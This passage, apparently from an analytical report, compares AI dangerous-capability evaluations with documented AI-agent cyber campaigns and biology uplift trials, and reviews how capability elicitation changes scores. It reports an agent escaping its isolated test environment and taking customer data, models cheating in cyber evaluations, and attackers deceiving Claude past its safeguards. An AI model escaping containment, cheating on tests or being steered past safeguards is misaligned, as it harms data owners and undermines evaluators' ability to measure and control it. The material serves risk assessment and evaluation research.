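Many of the weaknesses the agents found were old and simple, such as weak passwords and missing access controls. An agent can exploit those with far less ability than AISI's hardest range requires. A researcher's accident shows how little may be needed. He was using ARTEX for cybersecurity benchmark evaluations when his agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from WorkOS, which provides services to software developers. Help Net Security reported that the WorkOS application was on an older platform with weak protection and that the company's monitoring didn't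 flag the activity. This real system was less well defended than many simulated ones.

### How much the humans still do

CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, describes more skilled attackers. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. It ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

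A human operator gave instructions at important points and supplied information that the agents could not have found. Against a Greek government body, he provided a directory exported from its mail server in 2022 and a network key that he said came from a 2024 leak. Vapor Panda thus used already stolen material to give its agents hints and starting access, which the critics call generous when an evaluator supplies them. By comparison, the models on AISI's Zero Energy range started without any login details.

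Kaspersky, another security company, found the same division of labour in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and then installed software that let an AI agent work inside the network. Within three to four days, the agent had compromised accounts with control over the whole network. A cyber range that starts with the attacker already inside represents that second stage well.

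ARTEX also let one person do more. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that an attacker at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An agent may waste many of its commands, and the count doesn't measure intrusions. Meyers also said, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, that Vapor Panda was already sophisticated and had gained the ability to go after hundreds of organisations at once. That raises *N*, the number of attempts in the earlier formula for expected harm, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, and a success rate on a cyber range doesn't measure that increase.

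In every ARTEX campaign described here, a person chose the goal, even when agents did nearly everything else. Two accounts that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. IT-Online reports that the operator in the cryptocurrency campaign gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. A Google analyst said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking without a human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google's researchers called current use unsophisticated but effective. They expected noisy attacks with little or no human involvement within one to three months, and stealthier, fully autonomous ones within three to six.

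Amazon has since described an attack that may fit the first part of that forecast. In December it reported that an agent, which it judged with moderate confidence to be autonomous, took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes against one of its systems. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) explains that the system was a decoy and that the agent tried the fake login details Amazon had planted there. The agent was impressively fast, but it evidently didn't recognise the decoy.

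### Targets attempted and targets breached

Published victim counts for these campaigns differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because some count attempts. The largest discrepancy concerns ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software. A China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 stole credentials belonging to ConnectWise's cloud backup service and used them against its customers' tenants (their separate areas in Microsoft's cloud).

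Microsoft originally said the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). The 2,250 figure therefore counts attempts, although the FBI alert, as The Vanguard USA reports it, says the compromise gave access to that many tenants. Huntress, a security firm, confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later, it had seen sign-in activity at almost 1,000, with more than 300 succeeding, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Huntress may not have seen every tenant, and Microsoft notes that a successful sign-in doesn't prove anyone took data.

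It is also unclear how much AI contributed to this success. Huntress thought the orderly sweep through the tenants looked like a script working through a list, and the attackers had used stolen credentials for the hardest part, getting in. When the same group tried guessing passwords, it made more than 151,000 attempts and never got in.

CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda was active inside at least nine organisations after breaking in. The company also told a reporter that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That estimate includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded, and outsiders can't check it.

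| Campaign | Attempted | Known or judged to have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 organisations | Four |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | More than 2,250 tenants | More than 300 tenants with successful sign-ins |
| Password guessing by the same group | 327 accounts at eight organisations | None |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 organisations | Nine confirmed; about 140 with likely cases included |

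The ConnectWise figures give a success rate of at least 13%, and the Vapor Panda figures give one anywhere from under 5% to about 70%. They show that attackers who can choose among hundreds of targets don't need to succeed against most of them. Neither rate measures what a model can do, because the targets varied and people had supplied stolen information.

### How long the best models stay out of reach

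No attacker in these campaigns had one of the strongest closed models with its cyber safeguards off, as AISI's evaluators did on Zero Energy. The critics' premise is strongest on this point. How long it remains true depends partly on how soon somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability.

AISI measured that delay by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The delay was four to seven months, slightly longer than the four to six that the NCSC's Haigh cited. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it used few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly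 overestimated the delay.

A rough conversion, using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for task length, shows what such a delay means. If open-weight models follow the same trend *L* months later, the best closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/4.7)

which is 1.8 for a delay of four months and 2.8 for seven. An attacker limited to open-weight models would be working with tasks roughly a third to a half as long. The factor would be larger while open-weight developers had yet to match a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview's.

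Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would have put an equally capable open-weight model between August and November. This is only an extrapolation, but it implies that a test result only a well-resourced laboratory could achieve in spring may be achievable by winter for anyone with a downloaded model and a free scaffold. The scaffold is unlikely to be what delays attackers, since they adopted ARTEX within weeks.

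Attackers can also misuse closed models directly, as the 2025 espionage group did, so the delay doesn't guarantee a period of safety. They may not have to pay for access, either. Amazon found that ARTEX users were stealing the keys that let programs call AI models and using them to search for more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A stolen key lets an attacker use the model at somebody else's expense, but it doesn't remove the model's safeguards. For ordinary criminals, the delay can also be longer than AISI's figures suggest, because they may keep using a cheap model after a better one becomes available.

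### Tests and attackers compared

These records can't show what share of attackers has such equipment, because the attackers in them are not a random sample. Check Point's ten operators had left their databases open, and CrowdStrike found the South Korean operation partly through files its operator had exposed. Attackers' mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring revealed every operation in Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026). A careful group that runs its own model would avoid both, and may well be more capable than the groups researchers found.

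The evidence on ordinary criminals tends to overstate their use of AI agents. A search for ARTEX servers finds only people who already use agents, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming cases. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks with AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, but some of the increase may be due to investigators learning what to look for.

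The premise may therefore still be true of most attackers, especially the unskilled forum members in Collier's study, but it is false of some who have already breached banks and government bodies. Those attackers mostly lacked things other than tools or tokens.

| Affordance | In generous cyber tests | In documented attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One of the strongest closed models | Mostly DeepSeek; sometimes Kimi, GLM, Grok, Claude or GPT models |
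| Safeguards | Off | Few visible guardrails on DeepSeek; attackers deceived Claude in 2025 and switched models when Opus 5.5 refused |
| Tools and scaffold | Specialist software and a scaffold | ARTEX and similar frameworks, free to download |
| Token budget | Up to 100 million tokens a run on AISI's earlier ranges | About 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion; about 36 billion in a two-week campaign |
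| Number of attempts | Often ten or more on one target | Hundreds of organisations or thousands of tenants |
| Information | Hints, maps or descriptions of flaws | Public information, and directories and keys from earlier thefts |
| Starting access | Often inside the network | Stolen credentials, or a break-in by hand before the agent starts |
| Further training | Sometimes | Flashpoint reports custom models; Check Point found self-hosting mostly impractical |
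| Expert help | Usually none during the run | Skilled operators in state-linked groups; little expertise among most forum members |

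## Biological risk: high test scores and what novices did in the laboratory

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself because the work happens on computers. A biological attack also takes materials and manual laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the hard parts. Evaluators mostly use written questions, which leave out nearly all of this, so biology is the critics' strongest case. It is also harder to check against real attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so researchers have no attackers' records to study.

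Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that language models speed up research and planning, but argues that most of the later steps are physical and need equipment, manual skill and an intuition for why an experiment has failed. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and help with a few of the steps still leaves the odds very low.

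The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out how much partial help can add. If a model raises three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the chain rises from 0.5⁷ = 0.8% to 0.9³ × 0.5⁴ = 4.6%, almost six times as high. Repetition could matter even more. Someone who can try each step three times has an 87.5% chance of passing each one and a 39% chance of completing all seven without AI. As with repeated cyberattacks, the benefit of retrying holds only if the failures are due to bad luck and not a lack of skill.

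### The Virology Capabilities Test

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, practical knowledge that people rarely learn from a textbook alone. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, the VCT measures knowledge relevant to risk but not whether a model could carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

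About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions of the test they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. The newspaper reports that the test has 322 questions, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the total at 279 and uses only the 107 that don't need images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The report places Beam among the highest-performing models. Models were already outperforming most individual experts in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account that METR (2026) published.

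An expert score of 22% looks surprisingly poor, but the marking is strict. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the format, each question has between four and ten statements, and the answer must pick out all the true ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

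*c*⁵

A score of 22% then corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, and a score of 61% corresponds to judging 91% correctly. Someone who guessed would score 3%. These conversions are rough because real questions vary in length and difficulty, but they show that the experts knew much more than a fifth of the material and the models' lead over them is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

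### A trial with 153 novices

The largest test of practical help is a randomised trial by Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to one of two groups.

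The control group of 76 could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and research papers, but the team blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The control group's resources are close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

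Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received the goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

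Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). On growing cells, by far the most promising task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). However, attendance could depend on how well the work was going, and the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that one would appear significant by luck.

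The trial gave participants a working laboratory, free materials and models without filters, all of which an attacker might lack. Many participants would also have struggled to obtain the materials, the first obstacle Olvera lists, but the trial left out that step. However, the trial also restricted participants, who could not ask an expert for help or study between sessions and had at most 156 hours to work.

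More than nine in ten participants in the trial failed to complete the sequence, even though they had unlimited attempts within those hours. So bad luck on individual attempts is unlikely to explain most of these failures. The participants probably lacked skill, correct information or time.

### Why the trial settles so little

With only nine successes in total, the main result could easily have come out the other way. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. The tasks turned out to be far harder than the researchers or forecasters expected. At the control group's success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting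 a tripling.

The team combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

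The interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a reduction in success, no effect and a large increase. Applied to the control group's success rate, the core estimate gives about two extra successes per hundred novices, with an interval from two fewer to nine more. This is weak evidence of a modest increase and better evidence against a very large one, such as fivefold, at least for these models and these users. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which is another reason to treat the estimate as provisional.

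Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. But they suggest that the models helped people get started, and someone with more than eight weeks might turn an early lead into a finished result.

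### Studies done at a computer

Studies without a laboratory tend to find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and their co-authors, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. That ratio is fairer to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is also a ratio of success rates, and it is still much larger.

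On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and experts scored 22.2%. The novices had more time, up to 13 hours for the study's most involved tasks, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. The written results also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one coding task each.

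On one set of tasks, novices with models did slightly worse (53.4%) than those without (58.2%). Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the research paper on which those tasks were based, and they suspect that the models would have helped most with finding it. If so, the benefit depends a good deal on what attackers can already find. This result is less reliable than the others because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

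The study also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The team concludes that current protections hardly reduce misuse. That goes further than the evidence, since the participants were answering test questions, and at least one of the tests, the VCT, avoids explicitly hazardous material. A person openly planning an attack might meet more resistance.

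Planning exercises come closer to what an attacker would do, but they too produce only written work. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American think tank, found no significant difference between attack plans that people had made with and without a language model. The same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to biology experts and students and measured small gains that were also not significant. By 2025, Anthropic was finding notable gains in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. In one of those trials, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

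### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Whether the laboratory result will hold for newer models depends on why the novices failed. Improved written advice would do little for them if they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate model might change the outcome quickly if the advice was wrong.

The trial contains evidence for both explanations. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. But the control group grew cells more successfully than the team had expected, even though this was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but chose the correct materials at a similar rate.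 Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a journalist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. Their summary chart shows advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and contrasts an older model that picks the wrong materials and method with a newer one that picks the right ones.

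This is the best reason to think the trial is out of date. It also weakens one explanation critics might give for the gap between tests and practice, that the models' scientific information was sound and the novices failed only because they lacked manual skill. But correct advice doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. A novice still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work, and the new analysis covers only the models' advice. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

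### How well people use the models

Some of the weakness may lie with the users. In the computer study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. The novices evidently ignored or spoiled some good answers. Assisted novices did better than the models on some tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They scored 27.8% on it and the best model scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found questions from that test online.

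In the laboratory trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Usage over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Even the heaviest user's total was less than UK AISI allows a model for a single attempt at a narrow cyber task, although the two counts may not cover the same text.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily novices used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. They take this as evidence against a simple rule that more help brings better results. The evidence is weak because novices who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit. A trial that randomly assigned some novices to several weeks of training with the models would give a clearer answer. So would a trial that gave them a scaffold for checking the models'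 answers, which an attacker could plausibly obtain.

### Attackers who are not novices

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more than novices, the group companies' thresholds mention most, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The written tests may also suit these trained users better, since experts wrote the questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't use.

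Companies report their trials with such people in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise with the model as with the internet alone. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with models averaged 64% of the possible score and those without averaged 37%, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not judge even the best plans fully viable.

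| Trial | Participants | Task | With models | Without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same | Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten novices | VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Attack plan on paper | 0.64 of the score | 0.37 of the score |

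These expert trials are the closest evidence we have on well-resourced groups, which can hire biologists and equip a laboratory. Such groups face smaller physical obstacles, so a better plan is more likely to lead to a better result. But they might also have succeeded without AI. A model that saves experts six months of reading could matter a great deal or very little, depending on whether reading was what delayed them. No trial has yet measured uplift for experienced people doing laboratory work, so critics can't use the novices' poor results to dismiss this risk.

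### When one success would be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that averages are the wrong measure of this risk. If many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, he wrote in an essay that Transformer quotes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". On this view, a trial in which 5% of novices succeed offers little reassurance.

The earlier formula for expected harm shows what this argument needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attempt an attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success kills a million people. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, the expected number of extra deaths is

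100 × 0.0001 × 0.42 × 1,000,000 = 4,200

The same calculation gives 2,600 fewer deaths at the low end of the trial's interval and 16,200 more at the high end. Amodei is right that even a modest uplift matters, because one successful attack would do so much harm. But the trial does not establish that there is an uplift, and the estimated number of deaths depends mostly on guesses about how many people would try and how likely they would be to succeed without AI. Applying a ratio from single laboratory tasks to a whole attack is another guess.

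In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift is well outside the range that the 2025 trial suggests. The forecast also implies that the danger to the public rises less than proportionally with novices' success in a laboratory, perhaps because much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills.

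### How far a written score predicts practical help

The models in the laboratory trial included o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on the VCT's troubleshooting questions. Yet models in the trial often gave novices wrong advice about assembling DNA, so a high VCT score didn't guarantee good advice even on a related subject. This may be partly because the test supplies a well-posed question and a list of statements to judge, whereas novices have to describe the problem themselves and may be unable to check the answer.

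A high written score is poor evidence that a model gives novices practical uplift. It shows that the model may be able to help, which justifies testing whether it does. A high score probably means more for trained biologists, because they can supply much of what the test leaves out. As with other generous tests, a low score would be more informative, but few leading models will get one from now on, so the VCT is becoming less useful for ruling out danger.

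Another laboratory trial would have to be considerably larger to answer the question directly. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and the first bracket sets the standard of proof that the 2025 team used, with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With the rates that team expected, the formula gives about 75 people per group, which is what they recruited. If the control rate stays at 6.6% and a model doubles it, the answer is about 350 per group, or 700 people in all.

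A trial could use fewer people if it measured how far each participant got, as Hong and colleagues recommend, because partial progress gives information about everyone, not only the few who finish. It could also recruit people with a year or two of university biology, who would probably finish more often and may be more like the attackers who matter.

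## When the supposed ceiling was too low

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator got at least as much out of the model as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that evaluators can show this. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model fails a task, someone may still get it to succeed later with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have already found the best approach.

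Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. Like Redwood Research, they accept that a model's failure on a test can be reassuring if the evaluator was better at drawing out the dangerous capability than human attackers will be. They suggest that evaluators could get this advantage from access that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the chance to train it for the dangerous task. By this argument, a low score means little without such conditions, which the critics object to as unrealistic.

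A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that only an unusual set-up brings out. Evaluators try *n* set-ups, each with probability *p*ₑ of revealing the ability, and after release attackers try *N*, each with probability *p*ₐ. If the tries are independent, the chance that the evaluators miss the ability and an attacker finds it is

(1 − *p*ₑ)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*ₐ)ᴺ]

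If evaluators make 20 tries, attackers make 1,000, and each try has a 1% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that the evaluators never succeed but the attackers do at least once. If better equipment raises the evaluators' chance to 20% a try, that figure falls to about 1%. Attackers will nearly always outnumber evaluators once a model is on sale, so evaluators need better equipment to compensate.

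They lose that advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's parameters, and they might not match states, whose abilities are classified. Barnett and Thiergart concede that a skilled group might find it easier to attack directly than to get help from a mediocre model, unless the model let it work on a much larger scale. Some attackers in 2026 evidently wanted that scale, since they ran agents against hundreds of organisations.

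Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out the models' full capabilities. That was a judgement, but researchers have since tested parts of it by running the same model twice.

### Project Naptime

The best-known case began in April 2024, when Meta released a set of tests called *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Some of the tasks required a model to exploit a flaw in a short program. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

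Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model was given the program's source code and had to answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. They repeated the test with Naptime, a scaffold that supplied the tools a human researcher would use, let the model take up to 16 steps per attempt and automatically checked each solution. They also re-ran the original method for comparison. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tasks, which involve a common kind of memory flaw.

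| Model | Original method, one attempt | Original method, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Bhatt and colleagues had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as exploiting 5% of the flaws. That description slightly overstates the original method's results, because the benchmark gives partial credit. In the re-run, GPT-4 Turbo earned only partial credit with the original method, even in 20 attempts, but solved every task with Naptime. One attempt with Naptime's tools also scored far higher than 20 without them, so the tools helped more than repetition did.

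Glazunov and Brand recovered some of the missing performance by adding a sentence telling the models to look for a flaw and exploit it, which the original instructions had left out. With that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

On a second group of tasks, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but this overstates what Naptime contributed. Glazunov and Brand had also added software that made crashes easier to detect, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. They then noticed that many of the tasks had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, Naptime still raised GPT-4 Turbo's score substantially, from 0.32 to 0.55, with 20 attempts and the same crash detection in both cases.

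Naptime's own scores weren't a ceiling either. On the uncorrected version of these tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts and 0.68 with 40.

### Improvement for less than $36

Experts at Google had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, so a critic could say that few attackers would have matched it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, mostly from Princeton, asked what an attacker could achieve with little money and no outside help. They tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, on 36 tasks from a security competition for high-school students. In a single attempt, it scored 0.58 on average.

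Wei and colleagues then tried five ways of improving the agent. They gave it more attempts, allowed longer runs, had the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, trained it on its own successful runs, and had it redesign its scaffold. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which cost less than $36. Within that budget, rewriting the instructions worked best, improving performance by more than 40% over the baseline, to a score above 0.81.

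Part of that gain comes from retrying, because the baseline counts one attempt and the improved score counts a success in any of several. Returns from retrying diminish. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which the success rate after *k* attempts often followed a curve of roughly this form, with *a* and *b* positive:

exp(−*a* *k*^(−*b*))

If one attempt succeeds 58% of the time, *a* is 0.545. With *b* set at 0.5 for illustration, the success rate rises to 84% with ten attempts and 95% with a hundred. An evaluator who stopped at ten would report a rate 11 percentage points lower than an attacker could reach by spending ten times as much.

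An attacker can use this method only where he can start again from the same position, such as when studying a program on his own computer. On a live system that locks accounts after repeated failures, he may get only one try, and Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the attacker couldn't start over. He also has to know when he has succeeded. Wei and colleagues say that security tasks naturally provide a clear signal of success. That is true of a competition with a secret string to find, but it was less true for the cryptocurrency thief whose agents thought a website's "success" message meant they had stolen money.

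Even so, the study is better evidence than Naptime that an ordinary attacker could outdo an evaluator. The improvement needed no security expert or stronger model, and the team published its code. Training on just 33 successful runs improved the model on tasks it hadn't seen.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and then show that it has stopped. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough, because a flat curve shows only that more of the same effort won't help. In the Naptime results, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 after one attempt, 0.01 after 10 and 0.02 after 20 with the original method. An evaluator could reasonably have called that curve flat, yet the same model scored 0.99 with tools.

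### Re-tests in 2026

More recent re-tests have mostly varied the token budget. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed a model's results on cyber tasks, because most models soon lost track of the task. UK AISI, working with Irregular, found that models since November 2025 can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The same token limit that did little harm in 2024 had therefore become a source of error.

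In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the compute limits for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, changed both their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could complete. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, every model's time horizon grew with its budget, and newer models gained more. AISI wants evaluators to report capability as a curve over computing budgets instead of a single score.

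An evaluator's result can also go out of date because the developer keeps training the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the Mythos Preview that completed the Cooling Tower range in May 2026 was a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model under the same name. The April test, which the model failed, may have been accurate for the version AISI had, but within weeks its result no longer held for the newer version of Mythos Preview.

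A higher score may be inaccurate because the model cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs and better tools presumably give a model more chances to cheat, so evaluators who raise the budget also have to check how the model succeeded, as Glazunov and Brand did when they found the easy solution.

### Whether companies try as hard as attackers would

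In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded how well twelve companies' safety frameworks justify the claim that their elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match attackers. OpenAI scored 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero.

The companies did worse at accounting for how later improvements, such as new scaffolds or further training, could change a result. No company scored above 50%, and seven scored 10% or less. Microsoft does commit to retesting its models at least every six months to see what such improvements have added.

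Results published in 2025 suggest that scores can also depend heavily on how well a company carries out its testing methods. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Both tests measured AI research skills, but companies use similar methods to test whether models could help attackers.

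System cards from that year report some use of repeated attempts but little use of the other methods that Wei and colleagues tried. OpenAI counted a success in any of 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30 attempts. Neither company had the model rewrite its instructions between attempts or redesign its scaffold. Some later cards do report what skilled users can do with a model, such as the trial in which 33 biologists planned an attack with or without Mythos Preview.

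Outside evaluators could catch what a company misses, but they often have little time, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that went wrong.

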